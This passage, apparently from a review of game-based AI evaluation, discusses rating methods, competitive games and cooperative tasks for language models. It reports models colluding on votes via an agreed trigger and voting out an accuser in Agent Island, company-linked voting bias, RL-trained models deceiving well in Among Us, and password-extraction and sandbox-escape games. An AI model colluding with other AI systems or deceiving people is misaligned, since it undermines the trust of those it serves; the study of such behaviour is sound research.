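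The schedule of matches also affects the ratings. The team simulated removing each model and adding it again, using the strengths already estimated for each game. The top three models were rated 61 to 71 points lower after they were added back, because the simulated schedule gave them more matches against close rivals. A model's lead over an opponent varies a lot from game to game, and no single rating can fit all those leads, so the fitted rating depends on which matches supply most of the data.

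Success against one kind of opponent may also fail to carry over to another. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained programs to play a card game and ranked 20 of them twice, first by their results against each other and then by their results against two language models. The rank correlation was −0.12, so the first ranking did not predict the second. However, all 20 programs had win rates between 82.5% and 92.8% against the language models, which left limited room for differences.

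Copying prompts, rather than models, gives the clearest demonstration of how copies affect a ranking. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models, now old, on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. With 250 copies added, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell well down the Elo ranking. It was also the judge, so the original order is not reliable, but the fall doesn't depend on that order being right.

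A collection of games can have the same problem if several test much the same skill. Five of Game Arena's ten games are board games in which both players see the full state of the game. When Plomecka and colleagues gave equal weight to each category of games instead of each game, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra swapped fourth and fifth place.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a remedy from game theory called Nash averaging. In their game, two managers each send a model into a match, picking it at random with probabilities they choose. In a Nash equilibrium, neither manager can do better by changing their own probabilities. Nash averaging scores each model by its average log-odds of winning, ln(p/(1 − p)), against the equilibrium mix of models. If there are several equilibria, it uses the most even mix.

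In the cycle above, the mix is one third of each model, and all three score zero. When the copy of B joins, the two Bs share B's third and everyone still scores zero. The method guarantees that adding an exact copy of a model never changes the scores. If one model has better than even odds against every other, it gets all the weight. Adding weak opponents cannot inflate anyone's score, because those opponents get no weight in the mix.

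Nash averaging needs much more data than Bradley-Terry because it requires a win rate for every pair, whereas Bradley-Terry can infer the missing ones. Filling the gaps with Bradley-Terry predictions would defeat the purpose, because they assume there are no cycles and Nash averaging is meant to account for them.

A small change in results can also make the scores jump. Suppose model 1 beats model 2, and model 2 beats model 3, each 82% of the time, while models 1 and 3 are almost even. If model 3 has a tiny edge over model 1, the three form a cycle and tie. If model 1 has the edge instead, it takes all the weight, and model 2 drops from joint first to last, with an expected win rate of 18%. So a few games between models 1 and 3 can decide where model 2 finishes.

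*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that Nash averaging may rank models based on only a few tasks, even when there is plenty of data on others, and that a tester cannot give important tasks more weight by repeating them. It proposes voting methods instead, which treat each task as a voter that ranks the models. These methods ignore the size of each win.

Other researchers keep a statistical model but extend it to represent cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo gives each player extra numbers besides its rating, and it picked the right favourite in all three Go pairings. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) develops a more general model, with guarantees on its error. But copies of a player can still distort multidimensional Elo, and readers can no longer tell from two players' ratings alone who is likely to win.

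### Equilibrium ratings for larger contests

Nash averaging works only for two sides with exactly opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends Nash averaging's protection against copies to any number of players and to games where their interests partly overlap. It uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over combinations of choices, such as two models and a task, where no player can expect to gain by always making one fixed choice instead of following the random draw. A model's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who always chooses that model instead, so no rating can be above zero.

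Many distributions meet this condition, so the method chooses among them by minimizing the largest possible gain from insisting. It then fixes the ratings this determines and repeats the step for the remaining ratings. Standard software can do this efficiently. The ratings always exist and are unique, and a model that does at least as well as another in every combination never gets a lower rating.

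GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first when Marris and colleagues ranked models using 2024 results from LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks. Each was especially good at a different task. The tie is defensible, but it doesn't much help someone who has to choose one model. Marris and colleagues could not use Chatbot Arena's votes because only two models had answered each prompt, and their method needs results for all of them.

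Liu and colleagues built a similar three-player game, with one player choosing the prompt and two choosing models. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first throughout their test with copied prompts. The guarantee covers exact copies, but near-copies had only a gradual effect. To fill in the payoffs, they collected eight judge ratings for every pair of models on every prompt, a total of 544,000 ratings for 17 models.

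More recent work has focused on reducing the number of games needed. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares rating methods when the tester chooses each new comparison based on earlier results. Plomecka and colleagues report that Elo was a reliable baseline in this setting, while a voting-based method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, did better on real data from Atari video games. Game Arena uses Bradley-Terry, although three developers of the equilibrium methods, Siqi Liu, Ian Gemp and Marc Lanctot, also worked on its leaderboard.

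Game Arena plays fewer games between models whose order is already clear, probably to reduce cost. When its team applied this rule to a finished chess tournament, 1,462 of the 6,120 games were enough to put 98.9% of pairs of models in the same order as all the games did.

### What a single rating leaves out

Most of these leaderboards count a draw as half a win, so two models that draw 40 games get the same result as two that win 20 each. A forfeit usually counts as an ordinary loss, even if the model played well until it broke a format rule. ZeroSumEval gives models several attempts at a legal move to reduce such losses. The forfeit rate is still worth reporting separately, as clembench does with aborted games.

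A ranking also depends on whether it counts individual games or matches made up of several games. In one of *Alpha-Kitten*'s tournaments, this choice moved 23 of 50 programs by at least two places.

A model's average result can hide how well it does in each role. In Dark Hex, a Game Arena board game with hidden moves, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games, an advantage worth about 82 Elo points. Swapping seats balances this out, but it is not enough for a game like ZeroSumEval's Gandalf, in which one model guards a password and the other tries to extract it. For Gandalf, the tester can enter each model in the ranking twice, once as guard and once as attacker.

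Rating individual models from team games requires dividing the credit for each result among teammates. Game Arena avoids this by filling each team with copies of one model, so a rating in its Codenames-like word game measures how well the pair plays, not how well the model gives clues or guesses separately. If teams mix models, a tester can estimate each model's strength by assuming that teammates' strengths add up. The tester must also vary the partners, because no calculation can separate the strengths of two models that always play together.

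A team game should also count as only one result. Game Arena's scheduling software counted each two-against-two game as four results, one for every pairing of opponents, and so treated orderings as settled too early. In simulations of the word game, 1.68% of the orderings it treated as settled were wrong, compared with 0.26% when it counted each game once. The published ratings count each game once.

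Finally, a rating needs a confidence interval. Plomecka and colleagues compute 95% intervals by resampling each pair's games 500 times and refitting the ratings. The intervals for the 39 models are 13.8 points wide on average. The results distinguish the two models in 691 of the 741 pairs, but in only 11 of the 38 pairs that are adjacent in the ranking. The intervals account for chance in the games but not for the choice of opponents, which is why GPT-5.5's rating could fall so far outside its interval.

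### When to show the pairwise results

Game Arena's earlier release rated Claude Opus 5 at 247.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 243.3, close enough to suggest nearly even results between them. In the later data, their games against each other look quite uneven.

| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 |
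| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

Someone who wants a model for negotiations learns more from the last row than from either rating, even with only 22 games behind it.

A table like this, or a grid of every model against every other, is the better report when there are few models, readers want to choose between particular ones, or the results contain cycles. Ten models make 45 pairs, which fit on a page, but 39 models make 741, and each pair needs enough games of its own. For a large field, the tester can publish the ratings and list the pairs whose results differ from the Bradley-Terry prediction by more than chance would explain.

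## Competitive games scored by rules

The rules of a competitive game can determine the winner without anyone judging how well a model wrote or argued. But a model may still win because of something the tester didn't mean to measure. DeepEval's two games from 2023 are simple enough to check for this by hand.

### The public goods game

In the public goods game, the referee multiplies whatever the players put into a common pot and shares it equally. With four players, 10 coins each and a multiplier of 1.2, one round can go like this:

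| What the players do | Pot after multiplying | Share for each player | A player who paid ends with | A player who didn't pay ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four pay in 10 | 48 | 12 | 12 | – |
| Three pay in 10, one pays nothing | 36 | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| Nobody pays | 0 | 0 | – | 10 |

A player gets back only 0.3 of each coin they pay in, so within a round they earn more by keeping their coins, whatever the others do. The group, however, earns most when everyone pays.

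Li, Li and Liu found that GPT-4 and Claude 2 earned more than ChatGPT and PaLM in both versions of the game. GPT-4 came first when players learned only their own earnings, and Claude 2 came first when players saw a sorted list of everyone's investments. Li, Li and Liu concluded that GPT-4 and Claude 2 were better at making decisions in complex situations.

Every player receives the same share of the pot, so the difference between two players' earnings equals the difference between what they paid in. If all four models played in the same game, GPT-4 and Claude 2 came out ahead because they paid in less. Paying in less may be a good decision for a player whose goal is to maximise its own earnings. But self-play would rank a model that always pays above one that never does, because four copies of the first earn 12 coins each per round and four copies of the second earn 10.

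### Idiom solitaire

ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, beat GPT-4 at idiom solitaire, winning 67% of the games GPT-4 opened and 75% of those ChatGPT opened. It did at least as well against Claude 2. Li, Li and Liu concluded that ChatGPT had the strongest Chinese idiom vocabulary of the three, followed by GPT-4. But the games were very short, with each player giving only about one valid idiom on average before one of them failed.

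Li, Li and Liu also seem to have run few games. They drew 30 starting idioms and had every pair of models play in both orders, which suggests 30 games for each pair and order, but most of the printed averages don't fit that number. For example, a win rate of 78% is impossible in 30 games, because 23 wins make 77% and 24 make 80%. The smallest numbers of games that fit both the win rates and the idiom counts are between 7 and 10 in five of the six cases, and 4 in the sixth (8 would also fit). These numbers are inferred, and multiples of them fit too, but only if all the counts in a case happened to share a common factor.

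On this reading, ChatGPT's 67% was 6 wins in 9 games. If the two players were equally good, ChatGPT would do at least that well 25% of the time, and the 95% Wilson interval for its true win rate runs from 35% to 88%. Adding the games in the other order gives 12 wins in 17, and equal skill would produce at least that many 7% of the time. Against both rivals together, ChatGPT won 22 of 30 games, and equal skill would produce at least that many less than 1% of the time. So ChatGPT was probably better than its two rivals overall, but the evidence that it was better than GPT-4 is weak.

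### Agent Island

Murphy modelled *Agent Island* on the reality show *Survivor*. Seven different models play under random labels such as "PXBB". In each of five rounds, every player chooses another to talk to privately. All the players then make a public pitch and vote in secret to eliminate one player. The five eliminated players pick the winner from the last two.

Murphy's results cover 999 games and 49 models. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, whereas an average player would win one in seven. The rating model predicts that GPT-5.5 would win 64% of games against the second-ranked model, GPT-5.2.

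The software only counts votes, which reflect the opinions of other models. Murphy examined final votes between finalists from different companies and found that models from a finalist's own company were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for it than models from other companies were, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 11.8. The estimate was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists, 10.4 for Google, 7.5 for xAI and 3.7 for Anthropic, though only OpenAI's was clearly above zero on its own. The labels hid the models' names, so the voters may have recognised the style of a model from their own company or liked pitches that resembled their own.

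This matters for the ranking because the top three models all came from OpenAI, and an OpenAI finalist benefits when other OpenAI models are voting. Murphy acknowledges that the ratings don't account for such effects.

A player can also be voted out for making a correct accusation. In one published game, a player accused two rivals of coordinating because they had used nearly the same phrases. One of the two had openly said in its pitch that they had agreed on a common trigger for their votes. Three of the five remaining players, including both of the accused, voted the accuser out, citing its focus on alliances, and one of the accused went on to win the game.

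### Lying and spotting lies

*Beyond Static Truthfulness Benchmarks* turns the party game Two Truths and One Lie into a tournament. One model writes two true statements and one false one, and the other models try to pick out the lie. Every model alternates between the two roles. A model's LieScore measures how hard its lies are to detect, and its DetectScore measures how reliably it detects other models' lies. The tournament has so far been tested only in preliminary experiments with several open models, so the paper offers a design more than an established ranking.

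Scoring how well a model deceives separately from how well it detects deception can reveal differences that a single win rate over both roles would hide. *Among Us*, a test of 18 models in a social deduction game, found that models trained with reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) were comparatively much better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

A LieScore can still reflect things other than skill at deception. A model could make its lies hard to spot by writing about facts so obscure that no other model knows them. If one of its supposed truths is false, a detector may reasonably choose that one and lose the point. Someone therefore has to check the statements, which is some of the work the game was supposed to save.

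### ZeroSumEval and TextArena

In 2025, Khan, Alyahya and colleagues had 13 models play seven games for ZeroSumEval, with more than 7,000 runs in total. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for first place, and o3-mini-high came last. These models are now old, but some of the games had design problems that would remain with newer models.

In MathQuiz, one model is the teacher and the other the student. The software picks a whole number up to 1,000, and the teacher writes a maths question with that answer. The teacher must then solve its own question without seeing the number, or the student wins immediately. In one run the number was 439, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the smallest prime above 400 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6 and of 5 when divided by 7. Llama 3.1 405B failed to find the answer in several attempts.

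That was unusual, because the student answered wrongly less than 10% of the time. The student's side therefore won at least 90% of games. Having each model play both roles makes such a contest fair, but most results then reflect the role and are weak evidence of how the models differ.

PyJail had a similar problem. One model builds a restricted Python environment and the other tries to break out of it, but the builder must first break out itself to show that it's possible. Builders managed this less than 2% of the time, so their opponents rarely got a turn.

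In Gandalf, where an attacker tries to get a password out of a guard, most models kept the password safe. The few that extracted it were mostly reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, and so were the guards that gave it away. Their strength as attackers and weakness as guards partly cancel out in a combined score.

One of the seven games, Debate, is scored by a jury of language models rather than by rules. Alyahya and colleagues explain that the jury scores each side against a numerical rubric. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on judge models.

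*TextArena* (2025) covers a wider range, with more than 57 text games for one, two or more players. Models play online against each other and against people, who appear on the leaderboard as a single entrant called "Humanity". It publishes an overall rating and a "soft skills" profile for each model.

### Chess, poker and Werewolf in Game Arena

Google launched Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess exhibition. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* said that the exhibition was for entertainment and that the ranking would come from over a hundred matches between every pair of models. The September 2026 technical report by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describes 40 chess games per pair of models and 31,472 games of Werewolf in total.

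The technical report covers older models, chosen in February 2026, but it shows how eight of them did in three very different games. The poker figures are in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings per 100 hands | Werewolf rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | 3 |
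| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | 5 |

For these eight models, Kendall's tau is 0.50 between the chess and Werewolf rankings, but only 0.07 between chess and poker and 0.14 between poker and Werewolf. Eight models are too few for precise correlations. Still, chance doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro placed first in chess but lost at poker, because the 95% interval for its poker winnings is −19 to −11, compared with 40 to 54 for GPT-5.2.

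Gemini 3 Pro probably lost money because it played too cautiously. It raised with only 53% of its hands from the dealer's seat and folded to 44% of its opponents' raises, while GPT-5.2 raised with 92% and folded to 8%. Aggression alone isn't enough to win, though, since GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands and lost far more than any other model.

In the full set of Werewolf games, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles, so the models formed a consistent order. Random samples of only 1,000 games contained two cycles on average. A small tournament can thus seem to show that models counter one another's strategies when the cycles are only noise.

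### Models that write the player

*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a C++ program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War* in its place. During that hour, the model can compile the program, run practice games and read summaries of them.

Ten models wrote five programs each. McPheeters added nine competitive programs written by people and three simple demonstration programs, for a total of 62 entrants. Every pair played six games, for a total of 11,346. A model's score depends on the average rating of its five programs, so one lucky program isn't enough to earn a high score. The scale runs from 0 for the weakest demonstration program to 100 for Stardust, the best of the human-written programs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first place among the models, and together with GPT-6 Sol they were clearly ahead of the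 other seven.

LLM Skirmish ran a similar contest with earlier models, which wrote JavaScript programs for a different strategy game. Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of its 100 games.

These contests test programming skill more than skill at playing the game. McPheeters reports that StarSkirmish scores correlate strongly with scores on four public coding tests, though only ten models took part and only six of them had scores on one of the tests. The correlation is good evidence that the contest measures programming skill, but it also means the contest may add little information beyond those tests.

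### Seats and illegal moves

The tournaments differ in how they balance the seats and in what an illegal move costs.

| Contest | How it balances seats or roles | After an illegal or unreadable move |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEval, idioms | each pair plays in both orders | the player loses |
| Agent Island | new random speaking order in each phase | no stated penalty; only games with a readable final winner count |
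| Two Truths and One Lie | every model lies and detects | no stated rule |
| ZeroSumEval | every ordering of the models | feedback and another try, up to 3 or 5 attempts depending on the game |
| Game Arena, chess | 20 games with each colour | three retries, then the player loses |
| Game Arena, poker | every deal twice, with seats and cards swapped | one retry, then an automatic check or fold |
| Game Arena, Werewolf | random roles, rotating speaking and voting order | retries, then the player forfeits its turn |
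| StarSkirmish | same playable race for both sides, two games on each of three maps | not applicable to the model, which makes no moves |

Even within Game Arena, the same kind of mistake can lose a model a whole game of chess but only one hand of poker or one turn in Werewolf. The chess harness is deliberately strict. It doesn't list the legal moves, and after an illegal move it reports only that the move was illegal. The Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. A typical error was leaving the king in check. The chess rating therefore partly measures whether a model can keep track of the board, which is reasonable to test in chess but has less to do with strategy.

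A better harness can prevent most illegal moves. *AutoHarness* (2026) uses a language model to write the harness code and improve it step by step. The code reached a legal-move rate of 100% after two steps in TextArena's version of the board game Breakthrough, and after 20 steps in a "blind" variant. A model that loses games because of illegal moves in one tournament might do much better in another that provides this kind of harness.

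### Saturation and memorised answers

A fixed test has a maximum score, and once the best models are near it, the test no longer separates them. Murphy and Khan et al. argue that competitive games avoid this problem because a better model can always beat the current leader, and each strong new entrant makes the competition harder. They also expect memorised answers to help less, because games soon reach unfamiliar positions, and opponents adapt and can exploit a player that only repeats what it has learned.

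The argument about saturation holds only while there is room to play better. In noughts and crosses, two perfect players always draw, and no later model can improve on that. Murphy concedes that *Agent Island* would also saturate if models stopped improving at it, because the leaders would just trade wins. The student's side of MathQuiz was already close to its limit in 2025.

Ratings based only on games between models also have the weakness that they show which model is ahead but don't change if every model improves equally. To measure progress, a tester needs opponents that stay the same. StarSkirmish uses its human-written programs for this, and Game Arena matches models against several skill levels of the chess program Stockfish. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues warn that the Stockfish comparison is less reliable for models weaker or stronger than all of those levels.

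Models may have memorised chess openings, which books and websites cover in detail. The models in Game Arena all favoured the Sicilian Defence. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore ran a second tournament in which each game started from one of 20 openings, with one move already made by each side. The ranking of the 11 models stayed the same except that the top two swapped places.

The result from the 20 openings shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the Sicilian, but it is weak evidence against memorisation because those openings were among the most popular. Stockfish's evaluations are stronger evidence, because the models were roughly even in the opening and drew apart only in the middle of the game. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think is partly due to memorised openings. Memorisation seems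 to help the weaker models early on but not later.

A high score may also come from beating weak opponents. In poker, o3 and Grok 4 won similar amounts, 29.7 and 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands. But o3 won or drew eight of its nine pairings, while Grok 4 had a winning record in only three. Grok 4 made much of its money from large wins over weaker models such as GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. Removing the weakest models would probably lower Grok 4's average much more than o3's.

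### Which ability won

Several explanations could also fit the outcome of a game. Google attributed the early lead of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in Werewolf partly to their ability to notice when a player's public claims didn't match its votes. If so, one might expect them to be better at identifying the werewolves.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that identification precision was around 0.65 for every model, and a related score for successful voting was close to its maximum for all of them. The players tended to agree on a target and then vote together, so votes were weak evidence of what an individual model had worked out. A model might also suspect the right player but vote for someone else to protect its own role. Counting how often important players survived didn't help either, because sacrificing the Seer is sometimes the best move for the team.

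The results by role show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast hurt their teams' chances when they played the Seer, perhaps because they had trouble sharing what they knew without drawing suspicion. Gemini 3 Pro outperformed every other model in every role. Scoring the games by the rules of Werewolf is enough to establish that it was the strongest player in this group, but not whether it won by persuading others, concealing its role or working out who was lying.

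## Cooperative tasks with a checkable outcome

A win at Werewolf reflects several abilities at once. With a cooperative task, a tester can separate at least two of them, skill at the task and skill at working with a partner, by also giving each model the same task alone. A program can still check the outcome, such as whether a route reaches the exit of a maze.

### Two halves of a maze

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models this way. Its mazes are 6×6 grids in which 30% of the cells are walls and the shortest route is typically seven to nine steps. Two participants each receive a copy of the map with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together show every cell. The participants can write to each other in any form, but they may only move one cell at a time, and only when both agree. Stepping into a wall loses the game. A run ends when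 one of them writes the code word "ACTI!", or after 50 turns.

Each model faced three conditions, with 100 runs in each.

| Condition | What the model sees | What a drop from the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, whole map | every cell | – |
| Alone, split map | both incomplete copies | trouble combining two sources |
| With a copy of itself, split map | one incomplete copy | trouble working with a partner |

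The first two conditions rule out poor maze-solving as the explanation for a low score in the last condition, because in the second a single model has the same information that the pair has between them. A weaker partner can't explain the drop either, because both partners are the same model.

The separation isn't perfect, because a model working alone writes out its whole route and then gets a chance to review it, while a pair commits to each step as soon as both agree. Some of the drop may therefore come from moving step by step. A closer control would be a single model that has both maps but must move one cell per message. All the prompts also told the models the game was timed and they should hurry, which may have hurt pairs more, because sharing a map takes extra messages.

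The score gives credit for partial progress. If the shortest route from start to goal has *a* steps, and the last valid position is *b* steps from the goal, the score is

(a − b)/a

On an eight-step route, a pair that stops two steps short of the goal scores 6/8 = 0.75, and a pair that ends farther from the goal than it started gets a negative score. This measure distinguishes bad runs from very bad ones, but it can make a model look more capable than it is. For example, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39 in self-play but solved only 1% of the mazes.

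About half the models had nearly perfect scores when they worked alone with the whole map. Splitting the map significantly lowered the scores of about a third of the models, and adding a partner lowered the scores of nearly all the models. Small models that had been distilled, meaning trained to imitate a larger model, did especially badly in pairs. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when paired with a copy of itself, and GPT-5 nano scored 0.38 when paired the same way.

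In one failed conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first copy gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. Neither copy detected the mismatch, because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same either way.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest had almost no gap. GPT-5 lost little in self-play even on 10×10 mazes, so the 6×6 version would probably not separate today's best models.

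Newer evidence comes from programming, where splitting up the work is a more realistic problem. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added a human control to CooperBench, a set of shared coding tasks. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, so the tasks could be divided, but pairs of agents solved three out of ten.

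### The first message

In mixed play, the result often depended on which model wrote first. o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 and solved 52% of the mazes when o3 wrote first, but scored 0.62 and solved 31% when GPT-4.1 mini did. The 95% margins on the two scores are 0.04 and 0.06, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The transcripts suggest that this happened because the models imitated each other. When o3 spoke first, it typically described its half of the map cell by cell, stated its coordinate system and asked about specific hidden cells. GPT-4.1 mini tended to open by suggesting a first step and asking what its partner could see nearby. In a published example, o3 replied in much the same style as GPT-4.1 mini, mentioning coordinates but not sharing its whole map, and planning only the next move or two. GPT-4.1 mini also imitated o3 by adopting the coordinates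 it had introduced.

Davidson and colleagues tested how much the start of a conversation matters by replacing a model partway through. First, o3 wrote only the opening message to GPT-4.1 mini, and a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini then took over. That message raised the score substantially compared with GPT-4.1 mini in self-play, although o3 had seen only half the map and could not have revealed the route. When two copies of GPT-4.1 mini began the conversation and o3 replaced one of them later, o3 helped less the longer they had already talked.

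Having the stronger model start doesn't always raise the score. o3 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.76 in either order, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored slightly higher when Flash-Lite opened, though the difference was within the margin of error. The tester therefore has to run both orders, as with seats in a competitive game.

### Reading the route from a free conversation

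Because the participants can use any notation, no simple program can read their route from the transcript. Instead, GPT-4.1 lists the move agreed at each turn and identifies the notation, such as "row, column" counted from the top left. A program then tries a range of possible readings of the coordinates, checks whether the route is valid in the true maze under each, and keeps the most favourable reading.

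To check GPT-4.1's grading, the team had o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade 485 of the self-play transcripts as well. Agreement on success or failure was 0.77 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. At least one of the other two models disagreed with GPT-4.1 on 29% of the runs it had marked as successes and 5% of those it had marked as failures. But using the majority verdict changed the average score by only 0.01, so the averages are fairly reliable, more so than the verdicts on individual runs.

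Even when graders agree, the program that runs after them can score a solution wrongly. GPT-5 sometimes wrote positions as "r1c2". The program did not recognise this format, so it counted correct solutions as failures. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up and explored the maze separately. The program counted this as a failure too, although the instructions did not forbid it, so Sonnet 4's self-play score of 0.48 is probably too low.

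### More turns with the same number of words

When two models do badly together, their result doesn't show whether the conversation helped them. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by fixing how much the players could write and varying how often they could reply. Each player had 128 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A player could send one message of up to 128 tokens when the conversation had two turns, or eight messages of up to 16 tokens when it had 16.

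Players can always split a two-turn conversation into smaller messages, so in principle more turns should never make the result worse. More turns should improve the result if the players use replies to decide what to say next. Eisenstein and colleagues call a game "level-k interactive" if k messages of a given length are enough to reach a given expected score. They wanted games that need at least two messages. A game's level depends partly on the model, because a stronger model can fit more into one message.

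They used five games with 1,000 examples each:

- **Chess:** each player sees one position from the same game, and they work out which came first.
- **COVR:** the players answer a question about two images, with one image each.
- **MD3 and Tangram:** one player describes a photo or a geometric shape, and the other picks it from a set.
- **Name-game:** each player has a list of people, and they find the one person on both lists.

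Extra turns usually didn't help. On COVR, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with thinking (extra reasoning before each message) fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16. Without thinking, its score rose from 53.2% to 59.3%. In both picture-selection games, every model did worse with more turns, mainly because they ended the conversation early. In MD3, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average, even though the prompts encouraged the guesser to ask questions.

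Name-game was only an apparent exception. Its scores rose substantially with more turns, but mostly because the models had more guesses. A program that proposed a random person each turn showed a similar rise, and with 16 turns it beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking. A simple baseline like this is worth including in any cooperative test, because scores can rise with more turns even without teamwork.

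Very short messages may themselves hurt performance, which would make the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers therefore also ran a test with the length of each message fixed, so that extra turns let the players write more in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer 3.5 Flash still did not improve consistently on COVR or the picture games, although 3.5 Flash did improve at chess.

In chess, when one copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested an answer early and the other accepted it, the answer was right 95% of the time, compared with 91.4% over all its games with the same number of turns. The models were therefore not simply too agreeable, at least on this task.

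### A partner that knows the answer

Another way to control a conversation is to give every model under test the same partner. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, 2026) does this with an "interviewer" model that has a reference solution. The model under test writes a program, the harness runs it, and the interviewer gives hints about what is missing. The model then revises the program, and the cycle repeats until the interviewer accepts it or the rounds run out.

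The 55 tasks each have a list of requirements, some of which depend on others. A program gets credit for a requirement only if it also meets all the others that requirement depends on. One task asks for a program that loads a set of tweets, cleans them, converts the words to numbers, trains a classifier and saves its accuracy. A program that loads the tweets but fails to clean them scores one out of five, even if the later steps work. The tester compares the score before the hints with the score after them.

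With hints from GPT-4.1 mini as the interviewer, the share of requirements that o4-mini met rose from 50.6% to 58.9%. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 55.0% to 45.6% when it took hints from a copy of itself, so the hints reversed the order of the two models. Most models gained little when GPT-4o mini was the interviewer. These models are now old, and the scores varied widely around the averages, but the dependence of scores on the interviewer is a general problem with this design.

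Using the same interviewer for every model makes the results easier to compare, but the models still get different help because the interviewer responds to each one's mistakes. Rontogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that the same interviewer's hints may be more useful to some models than to others. GPT-4o mini, the model used to judge whether solutions met the requirements, also sometimes rejected correct work. It marked only 92.6% of the requirements as met even for the reference solutions.

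The design is less realistic because a colleague rarely has the finished solution, and a user may not know exactly what they want. The model under test also never has to find out what its partner knows, which is the main difficulty in the maze and in Eisenstein and colleagues' games. Some hints gave away a lot, such as one that told o3-mini which function to call and which dataset to load with it. All the models improved most on problems with datasets and the software environment, where a hint can supply a missing fact. *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER* (2024) proposed a similar method for existing tests, with modified questions, feedback and follow-up questions.

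### Who earned a joint score

When two different models solve a maze together, both get the same score, even if one of them did nearly all the work. The easiest remedy is to pair every model with the same partner, but the result may hold only for that partner. In self-play, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.76. When each was paired with Flash-Lite, which spoke second, Flash scored 0.71 and Pro only 0.54. Davidson and colleagues think Pro's short messages didn't explain enough to the weaker model.

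A very strong partner can also make differences between models harder to see. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.76, 0.48 and 0.55 in self-play, but 0.88, 0.90 and 0.82 when paired with Grok 3 mini, which opened the conversation.

To avoid relying on one partner, a tester can pair every model with itself and every other model in both speaking orders, then average each model's results separately as first and second speaker. With 32 models, this takes 1,024 ordered pairings, or 51,200 runs at 50 runs per pairing. Davidson and colleagues ran only selected pairings for this reason. The averages are a fair summary if models contribute about the same amount with any partner. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that this isn't always true, so the results for each pairing are worth publishing too.

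A tester can try to credit each step of the work instead of comparing whole teams. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to identify milestones, such as completing a part of a research proposal, and record who contributed to each. If a task has M milestones and participant j contributed to nⱼ of them, the participant's score is nⱼ/M. The team's score is the average of these scores.

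This formula rewards a minor contribution as much as a major one. It also penalises dividing the work. A participant who works alone and reaches all the milestones gets a team score of 1, while a team of five that reaches all of them, with only one contributor to each, gets 0.2. Zhu and colleagues found that the score fell as they added participants and attributed this to the difficulty of collaborating, but the formula alone could produce such a fall.

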